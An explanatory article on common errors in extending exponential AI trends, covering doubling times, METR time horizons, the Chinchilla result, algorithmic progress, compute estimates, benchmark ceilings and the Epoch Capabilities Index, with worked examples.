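# Common errors in extrapolating exponential AI trends, and how forecasters correct them

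## What a trend extrapolation is and how it can fail

A trend extrapolation predicts future values by fitting a simple curve to past measurements and extending it. The method is unusually important in artificial intelligence because several measures of the field have grown at a roughly constant percentage rate for years, including the computing power developers use to train a model and the length of the tasks a model can finish. Forecasters extend these series to estimate when AI systems will reach a given level of ability.

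### Exponential growth, doubling time and the log scale

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. (A quantity that grows linearly adds the same amount each time.) The doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double, stays constant under exponential growth and gives a convenient statement of its pace. With a starting value y₀, a doubling time d and an elapsed time t in the same units as d, the value is

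y = y₀ · 2^(t/d)

A quantity that starts at 10 and doubles every six months reaches 20 after half a year, 40 after a year and 160 after two years. Many sources give an annual growth factor g instead of a doubling time. The doubling time in months is then 12 / log₂ g, where log₂ g is the number of doublings per year. For example, fourfold annual growth means doubling every six months.

Taking logarithms of both sides turns the formula into

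log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + t/d

which is a straight line in t with slope 1/d. This is why forecasters plot such series on a log scale, an axis on which equal distances mean equal multiples: the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100, and exponential growth appears as a straight line. To find the doubling time, a forecaster takes the logarithm of each measurement, fits a straight line by least squares (the line that makes the squared vertical gaps as small as possible in total) and divides 1 by the slope.

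Four invented measurements show the procedure.

| Month | Value (minutes) | log₂ of the value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.32 |
| 6 | 22 | 4.46 |
| 12 | 37 | 5.21 |
| 18 | 85 | 6.41 |

The best-fit line through the right-hand column rises by 0.167 a month, so the doubling time is 1 / 0.167, or 6.0 months. At month 30 the line reaches 8.35, which corresponds to 2^8.35, or about 327 minutes. A straight line through the raw minutes rises by 4 minutes a month and reaches only about 122 minutes by then. It passes within 14 minutes of every measurement, so a reader who saw only the first 18 months on an ordinary axis might well accept it. But if the growth is exponential, its forecast for month 30 is too low by a factor of 2.7.

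The same equation gives the time needed to get from y₀ to a target y as d · log₂(y/y₀), so a doubling time that is 20% too long makes the forecast wait 20% too long. An error that multiplies every measurement by the same number is milder, because it shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. If all four values in the table were ten times too high, the doubling time would still be six months, but any target would arrive 3.3 doublings, or about 20 months, later than forecast.

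### The series that AI forecasters extend

Parameter counts and training compute both describe what goes into a model. Parameter counts are one of the older series. Parameters are the numbers in a neural network that are adjusted during training. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, in FLOP, used to train a model.

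A benchmark score measures a model's performance as the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks it gets right. Scores cannot exceed 100%, and the research organisation Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that the test no longer registers improvement.

Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get a series that outlasts any single test. It infers how hard each benchmark is from models that have taken several of them. The units are arbitrary, set by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI designed the scale so that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, so forecasters extend the ECI as a straight line without taking logarithms. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September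 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. When the index was new, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months.

### How METR measures the time horizon

METR is a non-profit research organisation that tests AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and started from 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest 66 take a person between one and 30 seconds, and one of these is to identify which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours,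 and the remaining seven are research-engineering problems that take eight hours each.

The researchers then timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, over more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. They set each task's length to the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which averages on the log scale so that one very slow attempt does not dominate. They had no timings for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves. METR has since enlarged the set to 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the lengths in the larger set are expert estimates.

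Next, each model attempts each task, about eight times in the original study, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Longer tasks produce more failures. To summarise that decline, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve for each model:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The fit gives each model a steepness β and a horizon h. When a task's length equals the horizon, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% point. If a model has a horizon of one hour and a steepness of 0.69 per doubling of task length, a 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the chance of success is σ(1.38), or 80%. For a four-hour task, it is 20%. This model's 80% horizon is four times shorter than its 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues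 found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter.

The last step is to fit a straight line, as described above, to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. Across 12 frontier models (those at or near the best measured performance when they came out) from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Readers can check this by hand using the two ends of the series. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings, in 2,253 days, which works out to one doubling every 193 days. This is shorter than 207 days because o3 lay above the long-run line, and a single model has a large effect on a calculation from only two points.

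Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons, so the procedure does not force them onto a straight line and the exponential growth is an empirical finding. Their analysis also suggests, however, that a tenfold step means less between 3 and 30 minutes than it does higher on the scale. The slope is more certain than the individual horizons. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in those timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

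A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is easily misread as how long the model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being even for every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems in a row still count as one-hour tasks, because anyone could split them up. The human in the comparison is someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, who would need longer than a colleague who already knows the code.

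The pace has changed since the original study. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.4-fold at a doubling time of 207 days.

### How people misjudge exponential growth

Most people who extend an exponential series without a formula make it grow far too slowly. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend series of the form y = e^(bx) by intuition. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) summarises the results. People correctly applied a constant growth factor from one step to the next, but instead of e^b they used α · e^(βb), with α at 1 or a little above and β typically below 0.2.

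For example, suppose a series doubles at every step and a person with an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 extrapolates it. The person multiplies by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, at each step. After five steps the true value has grown 32-fold but the person's estimate has only doubled, as if the doubling time were five times longer than it is. Longer runs of data did not help, according to the 1978 paper. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) found a much smaller error when the numbers decreased, though even then only about a quarter of those who saw numerical series gave the statistically correct answer.

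Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested whether the wording of a growth problem affects people's estimates. In March 2020, when the coronavirus had closed Swiss schools and universities, they asked 459 non-science students to estimate, without a calculator, how many infections there would be after 30 days, starting from 974. Some students read that cases grew by 26% a day, others that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate. Thirty days are ten doublings, so the correct answer is 974 · 2^10, or about a million. The median answer was 15,000 in the growth-rate group and 256,000 in the doubling-time group. In the growth-rate group, 90% of students underestimated the total, compared with 67% in the doubling-time group.

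Other students estimated how long the disease would take to reach a million cases. Their median answer was exactly right, 30 days, under both wordings, and only 21% of those who saw the doubling time gave too long a period. Stating growth as a doubling time seems to help, as does asking when a quantity will reach a threshold instead of how large it will be on a given date. Schonger and Sele also found that knowing about the bias did not protect people from it.

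It is less settled whether a log-scale graph fixes the problem. The 122 participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* underestimated growth most on ordinary axes, and *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) also found a smaller bias on a log axis among 521 people. But *Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023) describes the results of such studies as conflicting.

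All these participants were guessing by eye. A forecaster who fits a line to logarithms avoids their arithmetical mistake, but the bias can still do harm if the forecaster then lowers the prediction only because it seems absurdly large.

### Extending a line too far and bending it too early

A fitted exponential trend doesn't account for physical or financial limits, so it will exceed them if extended far enough. Parameter counts are an extreme example. GPT-3 came out about 15 months after GPT-2 with 117 times as many parameters, a doubling time of 2.2 months. A forecaster who extended that pace for four more years would have predicted models with more than 10^17 parameters by 2024, far more than any language model in use has had. Two points are a poor basis for a trend, but a longer and smoother series can also be the early part of an S-curve, which grows exponentially at first and then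 levels off.

The opposite mistake is to forecast too little growth, either by assuming a slowdown that the data do not yet show or by keeping to the long-run pace after growth has sped up. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and the long-run pace of slightly under two doublings a year implied a little less than 20 hours. Recent growth looked faster, so Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40. Within weeks METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

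That verdict was based on one noisy measurement, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but 27 hours is close to Cotra's median and well inside the forecast range. A forecast that looks badly wrong in March can look quite good by November, so judging it requires a stated range and a fixed date.

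Cotra went through most of the steps that any such forecast needs. The forecaster chooses a quantity, checks that its scale still measures properly in the range that matters, and decides which data points and dates to fit. The forecaster then asks what has driven the growth and whether it will slow down, hold or speed up. The remaining steps are to put a range around the central estimate, work out what the predicted value would mean for real work, and score the forecast once the date has passed.

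## Choosing the quantity: parameters, computing power or capability

The outcome a forecaster cares about is often hard to measure, so forecasters sometimes extrapolate a proxy that is easier to count. The forecast then depends on whether the proxy keeps tracking the outcome as well as on whether the trend continues, and a close fit to a straight line on a log scale is evidence only about the trend. Parameter counts fit such a line very well, but they stopped tracking capability.

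### Parameter counts and the Chinchilla result

OpenAI's first GPT model had 117 million parameters in June 2018, and GPT-3 had about 1,500 times as many in May 2020. The count doubled every 2.2 months on average, the same pace as between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Many people expected far larger successors. In August 2021 Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, told *Wired* that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. That figure was cautious compared with the trend, which would have reached 100 trillion in early 2022. Charts that drew GPT-3 as a dot beside an enormous GPT-4 were still circulating in January 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed them. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, but the most widely cited outside report put it at about 1.8 trillion parameters, which makes Feldman's figure about 55 times too high.

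The enthusiasm for size had a basis in research. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's performance improved predictably with its number of parameters. They advised developers with ten times as much compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. For the next two years developers trained most of the largest models on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), whatever the model's size.

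Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested that advice by training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. To check this, they trained a new model, Chinchilla, and compared it with Gopher, an older and much larger model also from DeepMind.

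The comparison relies on a rule of thumb for training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For every token, each parameter is used in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust the parameter. The last column below gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

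| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | 6ND | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 67.6% |

Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and used nearly the same compute, yet it scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. It also did better on most shared tests than Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters. Ranking the three models by size would have put Chinchilla last. Forecasters who predicted the MMLU score directly also underestimated progress. On average, 73 of them expected the best result to reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that mark in March 2022.

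The 2020 advice was also an extrapolation, mostly from small models, many with fewer than 100 million parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had also used the same learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the adjustments to a model shrink during training, for every run. A model measured partway through a long schedule looks worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so Hoffmann and colleagues argue that the earlier study underrated short runs and therefore the value of adding text.

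Under equal scaling of parameters and training tokens, the best model size grows with the square root of compute, so if compute quadruples every year, parameters only double. The 100-trillion-parameter model would need about 20 tokens per parameter, or two quadrillion tokens. Training it would take about 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP by the 6ND rule (six times parameters times tokens), which is two million times Gopher's compute.

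Parameter counts became even harder to interpret after 2022. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising training loss (the model's prediction error) on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use has a reason to train a smaller model for longer, because it will cost less to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter.

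Mixture-of-experts models made parameters harder to count. They send each token through only some of their parts, so they have a total number of parameters and a much smaller active number. Google's Switch Transformer used this design in 2021, before Chinchilla, and had about 1.7 trillion parameters, but it was less capable than later models a tenth of its size. In the compute formula, N has to be the active number. DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active ones, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the active number gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while using the total would give 18 times as much.

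Some forecasters still start from model size but combine it with other factors. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* also considers sparsity (the ratio of total to active parameters), pretraining compute and the shortage of training data. It suggests that models will keep getting larger but improve somewhat less between 2028 and 2031 than between 2026 and 2028.

### Algorithmic progress

Training compute ranks the three models in the table correctly, but it becomes a less reliable guide to capability over time because developers need less of it each year to reach the same capability. A forecast that extends compute alone leaves out this improvement, which is called algorithmic progress.

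Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured algorithmic efficiency by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Matching AlexNet, a famous image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the estimated pace could vary about tenfold depending on whether the chosen level was easy or hard to reach, since early models can reach an easy level just by using more compute.

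*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute a language model needs to reach a given performance fell about threefold a year. At that rate, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold. They used the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and assumed that

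capability = k · ln(compute) + b

where k is what a model gains from more compute and b is the quality of its algorithms. To find k, they looked at families of models trained with the same recipe at different sizes, so that algorithms could not explain the differences. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168. With k fixed, the researchers could work out b for each frontier model, and it rose by 0.297 a year. An increase of that size is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

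The estimate is fragile because k is in the exponent. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold improvement a year, using Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues also assume that algorithmic gains are the same at every scale, which there is some reason to doubt. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM design grows with scale. The same post treats the 2022 move to Chinchilla's proportions as correcting a single mistake in the 2020 advice, and developers cannot repeat that kind of gain.

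Even so, leaving out algorithmic progress causes a bigger error than confusing a threefold yearly gain with a sixfold one. Suppose a capability needs 100 times today's compute with today's algorithms, and compute quadruples every year. Growth in compute alone would take 3.3 years to reach it. Threefold algorithmic progress each year makes the combined growth twelvefold and cuts the wait to 1.9 years, and sixfold progress cuts it to 1.4.

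### Reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use

Many published compute figures cover pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Since late 2024, developers have relied much more on a later stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, describes how this broke the pattern of OpenAI's releases. Each numbered GPT model had used roughly 100 times the compute of its predecessor, which would have put GPT-5 at about 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI instead gave GPT-5 less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, because it was short of chips and reinforcement learning offered comparable gains with much less compute. GPT-5 was still clearly the better model, scoring 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5.

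Pretraining loss also misses progress made after pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposed it in November 2026 as a shared measure of progress. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. OpenAI's figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, takes this as a sign that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. Loss then began to fall about seven times as fast, according to Cotra and Denain (2026) in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. A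 forecaster who extrapolated from the flat period would have underestimated both the capability gains during it and the fall in loss that followed.

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares pretraining loss with AECI, a capability index on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, the same as on the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. The score therefore rose by 110 points for each 0.01 drop in loss between GPT-4o and o3, but by fewer than four between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

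Models also use compute when they answer. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP for a 1,000-token answer and 10^16 for one with 50,000 tokens of reasoning. A billion of the longer answers use 10^25 FLOP, as much as a large training run. A training-compute series leaves out all of this, although longer reasoning can raise a model's scores considerably.

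### What Anthropic disclosed about its compute

Laboratories usually keep training compute secret, so the recent figures in the series are mostly outside estimates. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10^26 operations, and that outsiders generally overestimated the company's compute. He also credited many recent gains to better algorithms and not only to more compute, according to the Chinese news outlet IT之家's report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

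*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning, but a reply by Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" in the statement allows for the largest models having used more. Anthropic had made a similar correction before. In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a writer whom Anthropic had contacted after publication to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

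It is easy to misestimate the computing power used to train a model. One common method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the length of the run. Leaked data cited by Transformer suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second, so 95 days at 35% of top speed comes to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The total would be 1.6 × 10^25 at 25% and 3.2 × 10^25 at 50%. The estimate can therefore vary by a factor of two even when the chips and dates are known, which they are not for most recent models.

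If every estimate of compute were too high by the same factor, the estimated growth rate would still be correct. An overestimate that grows over time is worse, because it leads forecasters to attribute to compute gains that came from algorithms. Suppose models improve over two years by as much as they would have from a 100-fold increase in compute alone. If outsiders believe compute rose tenfold, they attribute the other factor of ten to algorithms, which is 3.2-fold a year. If compute really rose only 2.7-fold, algorithms contributed 37-fold, or about sixfold a year. The mistake matters most for a forecaster who expects spending on chips to slow down, since they would then predict far too large a slowdown in AI progress.

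### The case for compute

McCandlish also stressed, IT之家 reports, that compute remains an important foundation of AI research. For some forecasts it is the best quantity available, because training requires chips, buildings and electricity that must be in place first. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* notes that a developer willing to pay for new power stations has to plan three to five years ahead, so today's plans give some indication of what will be possible at the end of the decade. Epoch AI used chip makers' expansion plans to estimate that supply could support a training run of about 9 × 10^29 FLOP, with a range from 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. This fiftyfold range is wide, but no benchmark provides comparable information about the future.

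Outsiders can also observe part of the total. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It is less clear who uses that capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) labels its estimates for individual developers as more tentative than its usual data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how they allocate compute, which would supply some of the missing information.

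Physical limits are particularly useful for ruling out forecasts. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that a 10^27 FLOP run would need at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000 in total. Releasing a model 100 times larger every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold a year, which You considered unrealistic. A forecaster could have used that arithmetic to reject the old GPT pattern before GPT-5 came out, but not to predict how good GPT-5 would be.

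### How to choose

To choose a quantity, forecasters first define the outcome they want to predict, precisely enough to measure it. "AI progress" is too vague to test a proxy against. "The length of software task that the best public model completes half the time" is specific enough, and so is "the largest training run by the end of 2028". Compute is the obvious series for the training-run forecast.

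Next, the forecaster checks how well each candidate predicted that outcome in the past, using data left out of the fit. Ho and colleagues did this for time horizons by fitting a line from capability score to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and testing it on the rest. The score accounted for 85% of the variation (an R² of 0.85). GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, accounted for 75%, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. The figure for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, was 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, which is too few to trust the result. SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that seems close to METR's tasks, gave worse predictions than guessing the average.

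A quantity's link to capability can change partway through a period even if the fit over the whole period is good, so forecasters should calculate the link separately for different periods or kinds of model. Pretraining loss fails this check, as the gap between 110 points and four showed. Compute fails less badly because its link to capability drifts in one direction and forecasters can add algorithmic progress as a separate term. Capability indexes work best for near-term forecasts of what models can do, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that they too measure only something related to capability, in units that may be uneven.

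The last step is to forecast with two measures and compare the dates. The example here is a tenfold increase in the time horizon, which is 3.3 doublings. The compute-only row uses Ho and colleagues' formula and assumes that compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms do not improve.

| Measure extended | Doubling time of the horizon | Wait for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | 3.6 months | 12 months |
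| ECI, at 14 points a year and 5 points per doubling | 4.3 months | 14 months |
| Training compute alone | 9 months | 30 months |

The first two dates are close, but this is only mildly reassuring because both come from tests of the same models and the conversion between them was fitted to METR's own data. The third date is far off mainly because it leaves out algorithmic progress, and adding that closes most of the gap. When forecasters can't explain why two measures disagree, they should give a wider range. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes a similar approach with four capability measures, judging each candidate curve by how well it predicts data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

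The procedure needs past data, which some outcomes lack. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolating capability works for tasks that AI can already do a little but misleads for tasks it cannot do at all. Computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do did not include programming, mathematics or image generation, so nobody could have extrapolated a trend for them.

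For such tasks Erdil returns to compute, using the human brain as a benchmark. A brain performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, or about 10^24 by the age of 30, and AI training runs had already passed that figure. Developers still lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil assumes that finding one takes between the compute developers have already used on AI, perhaps 10^30 FLOP, and 10^45 FLOP, with every power of ten equally likely. If the total compute used grows 1,000-fold by 2030, it covers three of those 15 powers of ten, giving a 20% chance of success, which Erdil halves to allow for errors in the model. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed upper limit. With 10^36 instead of 10^45, the same calculation gives 50% before halving.

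## Checking the scale: test ceilings and stretched units

A FLOP is the same operation in 2026 as in 2012, so a chart of training compute has fixed units. Capability has no such natural unit, so someone has to decide which tasks to include and how to turn the results into a number. Those decisions can make steady progress look like a sudden leap or a plateau.

### Why test scores flatten

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so a chart of scores has to level off eventually, even if the models keep improving at the same pace. The usual correction is the logit transform, which replaces a score p with the logarithm of its odds:

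logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit has no upper or lower limit. It is 0 for a score of 50%, 2.20 for 90% and 4.60 for 99%. Going from 50% to 90% adds 40 points to the score and going from 90% to 99% adds only nine, but the second gain is slightly larger on the logit scale, at 2.40 compared with 2.20. The second gain is also larger when measured by the proportional drop in errors, since the first step cuts them to a fifth and the second to a tenth.

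The next table shows an invented series of models whose logit rises by 2.20 every year.

| Year | Logit | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.39 | 1.2% | |
| 1 | −2.20 | 10% | 8.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 40 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 90% | 40 |
| 4 | 4.39 | 98.8% | 8.8 |

A forecaster who extends the raw scores from years 0 and 1 predicts about 19% for year 2, far below the actual 50%. Extending the scores from years 2 and 3 gives an impossible 130%. Someone who looks only at the last row might conclude that progress has stalled.

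Scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4, the hardest set of problems in Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, went through this whole range in 14 months. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A straight line through those two scores rises by 6.6 points a month and would pass 100% within two weeks of the second. The logit rose from −2.94 to 3.71. These scores give no reason to think that mathematical ability stopped growing in September, but the test can't measure much more of it.

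The logit magnifies noise near the ends of the scale. On a 100-question test, one more right answer adds 0.04 to the logit at 50% but 0.70 at 98%, and a perfect score has an infinite logit. Multiple-choice tests also need an adjustment for guessing. With four options, random guessing scores 25% on average, so forecasters should convert each score p to (p − 0.25) / 0.75 before taking the logit, which turns 40% into 20%. No transform can correct for an uneven mix of difficulty. If half the questions are easy and the other half extremely hard, scores will stall near 50% on either scale while the models improve.

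### All-or-nothing scoring

Sudden jumps can come from the scoring rule too. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for tasks on which small language models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

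Suppose the correct answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, it passes with probability q^10.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a fully correct answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
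| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

The last column falls steadily, while the middle one stays near zero and then rises sharply. A forecaster who had seen only the first two pass rates would probably have said that the models could not do the task and expected little change.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the correct option highest. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved gradually with model size. They also created apparent jumps in image-recognition models by choosing a harsher rule.

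Later work supports part of this argument. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successful forecast of GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems, made by extrapolating the average logarithm of the pass rate from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. But Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that on some tasks models stayed near chance until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even when scoring gave partial credit. In a 2024 follow-up, Schaeffer and colleagues traced some of the difficulty of forecasting to multiple-choice tests, where the result depends on how much probability the model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one.

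A jump in scores that disappears when answers get partial credit can still matter in practice, because a program with one wrong character may not run. Forecasters can use partial credit to see whether an ability is developing, and the stricter score to estimate when it will become useful.

### Joining tests into one scale

Every model from 2020 would have scored near zero on a test hard enough for the models of 2026. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that this also limits forecasts, since nobody can predict how future models will score on benchmarks that do not exist yet. To cover a longer period, researchers have to link several tests.

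The Epoch Capabilities Index links them with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question at the same time. In the ECI the test-takers are AI models and whole benchmarks take the place of questions. The expected score is

score = σ(a · (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is its steepness and σ is the same function that METR uses for its success curves. Two invented benchmarks, each with a steepness of 0.1, show how the method works. The easy one has a difficulty of 120 and the hard one 150.

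| Model's capability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50% | 5% |
| 140 | 88% | 27% |
| 160 | 98% | 73% |
| 170 | 99% | 88% |

Suppose the weakest model took only the easy test and the two strongest took only the hard one. The model at 140 took both, so its two scores show how much harder the hard test is, which makes it possible to place all four models on one scale. The table also shows why the index keeps needing new tests. Between 160 and 170, the score rises by 15 points on the hard test but by only about 1 point on the easy test. Epoch AI also notes that a wide range of capabilities produces almost the same score near 0% or 100%.

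ECI points are equal in the sense that, under this formula, a ten-point gain always multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. For both tests in the example, that factor is e^(0.1 · 10), or about 2.7. This assumes that scores follow a logistic curve. Another S-shaped curve could rank the models in the same order but space them differently, so the index is better evidence of which model is ahead than of how far ahead it is.

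The index's zero point is arbitrary, so GPT-5's score of 150 isn't "15% more" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130. Other outcomes don't necessarily grow in step with the index, so the rough conversion of five points to one doubling of the time horizon may not last.

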